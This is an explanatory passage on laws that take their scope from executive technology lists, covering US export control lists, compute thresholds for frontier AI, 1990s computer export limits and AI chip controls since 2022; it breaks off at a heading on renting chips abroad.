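# Laws whose scope depends on government technology lists, and how frontier AI falls inside or outside them

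## How a law takes its scope from a list kept by the executive

Legislatures often pass laws about technology but let an executive agency decide which technologies the laws cover. The agency keeps a list and may change it, so an AI system, a chip or a company can come under a law, or drop out of it, without a legislative vote.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that deleted the only entry for AI model weights on the US export control list, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and their entry had the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods (those with military uses as well).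 The rule was long and mostly about advanced chips and foreign data centres. The deletion took effect on the day of publication. Congress did not vote on it, and the entry was already gone when the 60-day public comment period began.

### Why legislatures hand over the list

BIS drew its power to do this from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act instructs the Secretary of Commerce to "establish and maintain a list of items" to be controlled, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Congress set out the purposes of the controls but let the department choose which items to list.

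Lawmakers usually write a law this way for speed and expertise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a bill has to get past more veto points than an agency rule does, so agencies can write more detailed rules and revise them sooner. Congressional offices also find it harder to develop deep technical expertise because they have to cover every area of government. For export controls, secrecy is another reason. The case for controlling a particular chip may rest on intelligence about a foreign weapons programme, which no one would want to discuss on the Senate floor.

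How much speed a legislature gains by leaving a list to the executive depends on the procedure for changing it. Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them, publish a final version and then usually wait another 30 to 60 days. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds a few more months. Congress exempted export controls from the notice-and-comment steps and, under the U.S. Code's section on *Administrative procedure* (2024), from the ordinary provisions for court review. The President only has to notify one committee in each chamber before the regulations change.

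This has disadvantages for the people the list binds. An exporter may first learn of a new control on the day it takes effect. It can also be hard to tell who made the decision. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although Congress had put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the list.

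A larger drawback is that such a law depends on the agency's willingness to act. BIS created the model weights entry in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme. The entry stayed on the list for another eighteen months but had no effect. In the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the scheme. A legislature can push an agency to review its list, and a fixed timetable seems to help. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a study which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval to meet.

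Legislators also worry that an overeager agency may extend a law too far. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a purpose clause to guard against this, for instance one that confines updates to "the most advanced models to date" or to models that materially raise a stated risk. Without some such limit, an agency might apply a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

### Static and dynamic reference

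Some laws borrow a list that an agency already keeps for another purpose, and then a few words of drafting make a great difference. A static reference adopts one fixed version of the list. Such a clause might read:

> "Covered technology" means any item on the Commerce Control List as it stood on 1 January 2026.

A dynamic reference adopts the list as it stands from time to time:

> "Covered technology" means any item on the Commerce Control List, as amended from time to time.

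Suppose that one law on foreign takeovers used the static clause and another used the dynamic clause. The first would still cover the model weights described in the entry, because the entry was on the list on 1 January 2026. The second would have stopped covering them on 19 November, perhaps without the knowledge of anyone who had voted for it. BIS deleted the entry with exports in mind, and the dynamic clause would apply that decision to takeovers even though the reasons for it may not hold there.

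A static reference keeps the decision with the legislature and lets companies know whether the law covers them, but it goes out of date. Drafters have sometimes tried to keep the certainty and avoid the ageing by writing in a placeholder that an agency can later replace. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a training compute threshold for the models it covered until 1 January 2027, after which a state agency was to set the threshold. If the agency had adopted no regulation by that date, the original threshold would have stayed in force until it did.

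### What the US Constitution allows

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the courts have long held that Congress may not give it away. In practice, this rule is easy to satisfy. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle," meaning a general policy to pursue and boundaries to its authority. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

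Congress set up a fund to subsidise "universal service", meaning basic communications for people who might otherwise go without. It defined the service as an "evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission must reset periodically as technology advances. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Congress had told the commission what to consider each time, including whether a service is essential to education, health or safety and whether a substantial majority of households already subscribe to it. The ruling bears closely on technology lists, because under it an agency may keep updating a definition so long as Congress sets the criteria. Export lists are even safer from this kind of challenge, because Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, and Justice Gorsuch, who dissented, both think Congress may delegate more freely in foreign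 affairs.

Courts are stricter about whether Congress delegated the decision in the first place. They used to have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to it. A court today would more likely decide for itself what counts as small, unless Congress had expressly told the department to define the term.

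In February 2026 the Court read an emergency powers statute just as closely. The President had claimed that his authority to "regulate" importation let him impose tariffs, and six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that it did not. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) that the six disagreed with one another about the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political weight.

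These rulings pose little risk to BIS because it has an express instruction to keep a list. An agency would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if it tried to regulate frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) under an older statute that does not mention them.

### Four kinds of list item

The simplest item on a technology list is a named field, such as "artificial intelligence". That term covers almost any AI system, even a spam filter. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an umbrella term with no single agreed definition, and notes that a legislator needs one broad enough to last and narrow enough that companies know whether it affects them. Definitions also become outdated. In 2020 Congress defined AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". In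 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development added the word "content" to its similar definition, partly because of systems that generate text and images. A lawyer could now argue, though not very convincingly, that a program that writes essays falls outside the American wording. The name of the field can change too. In the November 2026 rule BIS used "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order required it.

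A technical specification describes an item by properties that an engineer can measure. For AI chips, the main property in US rules is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for the length of the numbers the chip processes. A new product escapes a specification if it gets the same results through a property the specification omits, or if its designers keep it just below the threshold. Chip buyers can also reorganise to stay below a threshold. The November rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and it adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a linked whole. On the day the rule appeared, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to such companies from the rest.

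An agency can also designate a single product or company. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that it considers a threat. It can also tell one company by letter, without a public rule, that it now needs a licence. This is known as an "is informed" letter. Because a designation names its target, nobody has to guess what a description covers, so it works well against a system or company that officials already know. It doesn't cover one they haven't noticed, and a successor model or new subsidiary may fall outside it. In September 2025 BIS published a rule to extend its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

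Legislators have favoured the remaining kind, the compute threshold, for frontier models. Working out which models it covers takes some arithmetic.

### Counting training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.14. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, and a compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to the model or its developer. Chip makers quote a different unit, FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

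For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

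Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and a training text of 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³):

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just over the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish the larger run in two weeks at full speed. In practice they would need longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

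The threshold is appealing largely because a developer knows both numbers before training starts and can do this calculation then. A regulator can check the result afterwards against the chip-hours a cloud company billed. Tests of what a model can do can only be run once the model exists, and evaluators do not agree on which tests to use.

But the sum covers only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It leaves out experimental runs and the later fine-tuning on smaller, more carefully chosen data. There is no agreed standard for what to count, and the drafters of the EU's Act chose to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice matters because the gains from methods applied after pre-training are equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds*.

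The sum also leaves out inference, the computing that a model uses each time it answers. A developer can get better answers from the same pre-training run by letting the model reason at length before it replies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) made the shift from pre-training to inference its main challenge to the frontier AI laws of the time. The essay also suggested that progress through larger pre-training runs might be "hitting a wall", but its legal point does not depend on that forecast, because a threshold that leaves out inference will miss the gains from it whether or not pre-training runs keep growing.

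A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds* cites an estimate that these improvements contribute as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, four doublings in three years would reduce the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP model to about 6 × 10²⁴, below both the American and European thresholds. Some specialised models already need far less compute than either threshold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a tiny fraction of the compute used for a large language model. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

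### Under-coverage, over-coverage and update lag

Under-coverage means that a list misses things the law was meant to reach, and over-coverage means that it catches things the law was not. Guarding against one tends to cause the other, as successive drafts of SB 1047 show. In May 2024 the bill covered any model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model trained on enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The second test guarded against under-coverage as training grew more efficient. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and added a condition that the training must also have cost more than $100 million. This condition guarded against over-coverage, but it would have let more and more large models out of the law as computing got cheaper. A state agency could have changed the compute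 figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

Update lag is the time between a change in technology and the corresponding update to the list. An agency with the power to amend a list may still be slow to do so, and laws differ in how much they require of the agency. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend the threshold itself, with SB 53, California's later law on frontier models, which requires only a yearly reassessment. Some delays are unrelated to technology. BIS took eighteen months to delete the model weights entry after disowning it, and the deletion was not a response to any advance in AI.

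These measures apply equally well to the computer export limits of the 1990s and to the frontier AI rules in force in December 2026. Readers can use them to compare ten laws and lists that otherwise have little in common, by what each one failed to cover, what it covered by mistake and how long a correction took.

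## Computer export thresholds, 1991 to 2006

For about fifteen years, the US government used a speed threshold to decide which computers needed an export licence, and no other compute threshold in law has a longer completed history. Officials raised the threshold almost a thousandfold, then replaced its unit of measurement in 2006.

Officials wanted to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes, which could use them to simulate nuclear explosions, design aircraft and break codes. But ordinary office computers reached the restricted speeds within a few years, so officials had to keep raising the threshold.

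### How officials scored a computer

The measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), and its unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To score a processor, an exporter multiplied its speed by an adjustment for the length of the numbers it handled, much as the US chip rules of the 2020s do:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

TP is the processor's theoretical performance in MTOPS, R is its speed in millions of operations per second, and WL is the length of the numbers in bits. The adjustment for length is 1 for 64-bit numbers and two thirds for 32-bit numbers, so a processor performing a billion 64-bit operations per second scored 1,000 MTOPS. For a computer with several processors, the exporter added up their scores, counting each one after the first at less than its full score.

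The MTOPS score was calculated without running a program, and it could be a poor guide to a computer's actual speed. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory, which often limits the speed of large calculations. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded by the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The government kept using it for another ten years.

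### How often the threshold rose

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for exports of any computer above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination, and Commerce sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies, in tier 1, needed no licence. Commerce allowed almost no exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. The main disputes were about tier 3, some 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, military buyers in tier 3 faced a lower threshold than civilian ones.

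The President announced each change, and the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) then wrote it into the regulations without first asking for comments. The table gives the general threshold up to 1994 and the tier 3 thresholds after that. The "notice" column refers to a duty Congress added in 1997.

| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Notice required above (MTOPS) | Hardware of the time (MTOPS) |
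|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – | – |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | 2,000, under the 1997 Act | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | 6,500 from January 2000 | Power Mac G4, 450 MHz: 2,775 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military | 12,500 from August 2000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from February 2001 | Eight-processor computer due in early 2001: 26,000 |
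| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 from March 2001 | New single chip: 6,100 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 from March 2002 | Server with 32 Itanium processors: about 190,000 |

The increases came at uneven intervals. After October 1995 the President announced no change for 45 months. He announced an increase in July 1999, and he and his successor announced four more over the next 30 months, an average of one every seven and a half months. The tier 3 threshold then stayed at 190,000 MTOPS until 2006.

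Processors improved more steadily. The Intel 386, a 1985 chip, scored about 6 MTOPS, and by late 2000 the industry expected to sell one that scored 6,100. That thousandfold increase in fifteen years amounts to a doubling every eighteen months. At that pace, processors became more than five times faster during the 45 months without a change. Between October 1995 and January 2002, the threshold for civilian buyers doubled about every sixteen months, slightly faster than chip performance, because officials were also allowing for computers with more chips.

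### Congress adds a waiting period

Congress intervened through the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. That same month, a Chinese military research institute returned a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold to it without a licence. Russia had also evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

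The Act required companies to tell Commerce before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. The company needed a licence only if one of them, or Commerce itself, objected in writing within ten days.

The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS figure, but only 180 days after sending a report to four congressional committees. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. Congress defined the covered countries by static reference to Commerce's tier 3 list "as in effect on June 10, 1997". The President could remove most countries from the list 120 days after a separate report.

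The wait applied to the notice threshold, so the President could still raise the licence threshold at once. He did this for civilian buyers in August 1999. The bureau's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) kept the notice requirement for any sale above 2,000 MTOPS until 23 January 2000 and delayed the higher licence threshold for military buyers until the same date.

As a result, new notice thresholds were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The 6,500 MTOPS threshold came into force on 23 January 2000, and nine days later the President announced its replacement, 12,500 MTOPS. By the time the Bureau of Export Administration brought that in on 14 August, the President had already announced a threshold of 28,000, which lasted only a few weeks, from February to March 2001.

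In October 2000 Congress cut the wait from 180 days to 60 for later reports. If processors double in speed every eighteen months, they become about a quarter faster in 180 days and 8 per cent faster in 60. The wait therefore mattered, but it accounted for only a small part of the update lag. The President had taken 45 months to propose an increase, and there was no waiting period for the first 25 of them.

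### The Power Mac G4

The White House predicted in July 1999 that companies would be selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by around the end of the year. Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August. TechJunkie, a technology website, puts the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. That was above the notice threshold then in force but well below the one due in January 2000.

Apple used this in an advertisement claiming that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*). According to an Associated Press story reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not market the G4 until January.

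Apple could sell a G4 to a civilian buyer in China if it filed a notice and no agency objected within ten days. Only military and weapons-related buyers needed a licence from the start. But a company can hardly file a notice and wait ten days for every desktop computer it sells, so the effect may have been close to a ban. The rules plainly covered too much, and they still applied to the G4 for almost five months after the government had decided that computers of this speed were too common to control.

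The Act also required Commerce to check on every computer above the threshold after delivery. By January 2002, Commerce had about 700 checks outstanding in China, some for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly examined the reasons given for raising the thresholds. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the President's August 2000 report with a 1998 government-sponsored study. The study listed 172 military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report mentioned only 22. Defense officials said they had relied on the study because they lacked the resources to do their own review, and had chosen to report on three of its ten categories.

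The President's December 2001 report supporting the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS was weaker still. It named ten companies as makers of servers with 32 Itanium processors and predicted that these servers would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when GAO contacted the companies that May, only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they had not done a formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

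Commerce replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly, including the worldwide market, but gave GAO no documents showing this review. The increase took effect anyway. The Act gave the committees time to read the President's report but no power to reject it, so a poor justification had no legal consequence unless Congress passed a new law.

### Clusters

Commerce scored each computer separately, but by May 1999 its technical advisers had told it that people were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. That was two and a half times the licence threshold that the President set in August 2000. The parts were easy to buy, and each was far below the threshold. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that none of the three alternatives Commerce's advisers had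 examined would solve the problem.

However, a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines by hand. The State Department still argued in 2002 that clustering had made computers impossible to control effectively.

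GAO's position shifted somewhat. In 2000 it used clusters to show that the controls did not work, and in 2002 it objected that the higher threshold would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. Both points can be true, because clustering gave a foreign weapons laboratory a slower and more laborious way to run the same calculations. The controls could therefore hinder the laboratory without stopping it.

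### Adjusted peak performance

BIS replaced MTOPS on 24 April 2006 with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion FLOP per second. The new measure counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and it gave different weights to two kinds of processor:

APP = 0.9 × (vector teraflops) + 0.3 × (other teraflops)

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, were typical of expensive, specially ordered supercomputers in 2006. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A vector computer reached it at 0.83 teraflops and a computer with ordinary processors at 2.5 teraflops, so the ordinary computer could have three times the nominal speed before it needed an export licence.

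The new formula fixed two faults in MTOPS that BIS described in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed in large numbers for video and sound. Counting them could double a computer's score even though the computer was no better at scientific work. A collection of cheap processors could also score as high as a vector supercomputer, although the supercomputer mattered far more for weapons research.

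The new measure did not solve the clustering problem. BIS set the threshold partly because clusters in China already ranked among the world's fastest computers, and it concentrated on the specialised machines it thought it could still control. Few of those machines were left to license, and BIS expected applications to fall by six, or about 90 per cent, over the following six months.

The government replaced MTOPS without the change in statute that Commerce had told GAO in 2002 it would need. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions, and in February 2006 the President reported the 0.75 WT threshold to Congress under the existing procedure. Title 50 of the U.S. Code still refers to composite theoretical performance and 2,000 MTOPS.

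Other old numbers stayed in the regulations. One rule required Commerce to notify Congress before it licensed sensitive computers for military or police buyers in countries the US listed as supporters of terrorism, but exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. That exemption had no effect after 1998, when the general control threshold rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS. BIS overlooked it through several threshold increases and deleted it only in 2006. For the same countries, BIS kept a separate threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, and converted it to 0.00001 WT.

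### Too slow or too loose

Computer companies thought the government's export thresholds always lagged behind the technology. When the government raised them in early 2000, the companies' trade association, CCIA (2000), welcomed the change as only "a temporary reprieve". The government had already partly conceded the point in July 1999 by promising to review the thresholds every six months, a promise the Bureau of Export Administration repeated in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

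Critics in Congress thought the government was relaxing the controls too easily. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 1999, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee argued that the government needed to keep track of where American computers went. There was also little evidence that companies lost much business because of the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. In 2001 Commerce approved 15 of the 16 licence applications it received for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

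The companies have the better case for the years up to early 2000, when the thresholds covered a desktop computer, and the critics for 2002, when the President raised the threshold to 190,000 to match a server that almost nobody sold. In both periods officials were following the market. Defense officials admitted to GAO that the 2002 figure had been determined by market conditions and by what the government believed it could control.

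Setting the threshold by military risk would have been difficult too. In a 2001 report, the Energy Department judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, and by 2004 some new desktop computers were that fast. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of the time, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, about a third the speed of a Power Mac G4.

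## Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 BIS returned to speed thresholds, this time for AI chips. The thresholds of the 1990s had gone out of date because ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed them. The problem with the new thresholds was that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made slower versions of its products that stayed just within the limits and sold them in China.

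The thresholds are in ECCN 3A090, an entry on the Commerce Control List that BIS can change without first asking for comments. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before 3A090 existed, the government used an "is informed" letter to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China.

### The first test: speed and connections

BIS created the entry on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. From 21 October an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

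- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The second condition was there because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to share results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle much of the time.

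BIS evidently designed the test to cover the A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and has connections that run at exactly 600 GB/s.

A designer could avoid the controls by reducing either a chip's processing speed or its connection speed, and gave up less by slowing the connections. By early November 2022 Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it introduced the H800, an H100 with its connections slowed from the usual 900 GB/s. Both chips kept their full processing speed for AI work, and neither needed a licence.

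The H800's slower connections were a nuisance that good engineers could partly overcome. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reported setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent, to manage communication, although an H100 would also have needed some units for this.

### Total processing performance and performance density

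BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with a second rule under the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had learned that chips outside the first test could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The new test took effect on 17 November 2023, and BIS left connections out of it altogether. It used two other measures, of which the main one was total processing performance (TPP):

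TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because engineers count each step as two operations. An exporter works out the score for each length of number the chip can handle and takes the highest. For 16-bit numbers:

- A100: 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
- H20, a later chip for the Chinese market: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

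The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by padding a chip with cheap, old-fashioned silicon. BIS placed a chip in 3A090 if it fell in any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
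| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence for the data centre chips in paragraph a, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. For the weaker chips in paragraph b, an exporter could notify BIS, wait 25 days and ship if the government raised no objection.

BIS added a density test to stop customers from buying many small chips that together matched a restricted one. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. A tenth of an H100 would fall outside the entry, because its TPP would be 1,583 and the entry covers nothing below 1,600, whatever its density. But connecting ten times as many chips would be slow and expensive, for the same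 reasons that clusters were a poor substitute for a supercomputer in the 1990s.

The table below gives these measures for Nvidia's main chips. The last column shows memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory), which neither test included.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Connections (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
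| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The 2023 test covered the A800 and H800. It also covered a graphics card for video games, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS had tried to avoid controlling such products by exempting chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. Exporters could use the 25-day notice procedure for the 4090, but Nvidia instead released a version for China with 11 per cent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

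### The H20

By November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, the trade press was describing the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 in the third row of the table, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 in the fourth row, so it needed neither a licence nor a notice.

The rule left very little room for a chip better than the H20, which is as large as an H100 but has 15 per cent of its processing speed. The H20's size helps it qualify, because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 has to cover more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. That is close to the 858 square millimetres that a standard chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 would have needed a density below 1.6 to avoid a notice, and so more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon.

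The H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H100. Memory speed matters little for training, which is usually limited by processing speed, but it matters a great deal for inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory. When the chip is serving few users at once, it can spend most of its time reading. As developers moved more of their computing from training to inference, the H20 became more useful without any change to the chip.

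BIS extended its controls to memory in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The rule added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The paragraph covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese chip designer therefore needed a licence to import the memory stacks, while Nvidia could still ship H20s containing the same kind of memory.

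Four months later, on 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, connection speed or combination of the two. The published entry contained none of these limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

The policy lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences, and in August officials confirmed that the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. BIS had restricted the chip and then allowed its sale, both without amending 3A090. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies in China from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

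### The H200, and a change outside the list

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Justice Department announced the same day that it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

On 15 January 2026, BIS carried out the President's decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 stayed in 3A090.a, with a TPP more than three times the threshold, and exporters still needed a licence. But for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming it should refuse.

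BIS chose these numbers to fit existing products, as it had in 2022. The fastest chip it named, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's next-generation chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so it remained restricted.

The conditions capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold to customers in the United States, and required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment before it left. The exporter also had to show that the exports would not make any American customer wait longer, and to name any remote users from China and seven other places. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

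The new policy applied only to buyers located in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chip for its subsidiary in Singapore, BIS would still presume refusal. Whether such a sale had needed a licence at all during 2025 became disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rules were unclear after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, because that rule had absorbed some of the agency's older guidance. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, and puts its possible length at 18 months. The January rule supports the officials who denied there was a gap, since BIS is unlikely to have set a policy for reviewing applications that nobody needed to make.

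Chips made to order raise a related difficulty. A chip factory, or foundry, may not know the TPP of a chip that another company designed, and a designer working for a banned customer has reason to lie. In 2024 researchers found silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor made by Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. One way to rebut the presumption was to count the chip's transistors, which a foundry can do itself. In November 2026 BIS withdrew some of the ways to rebut it for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

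### Renting chips abroad

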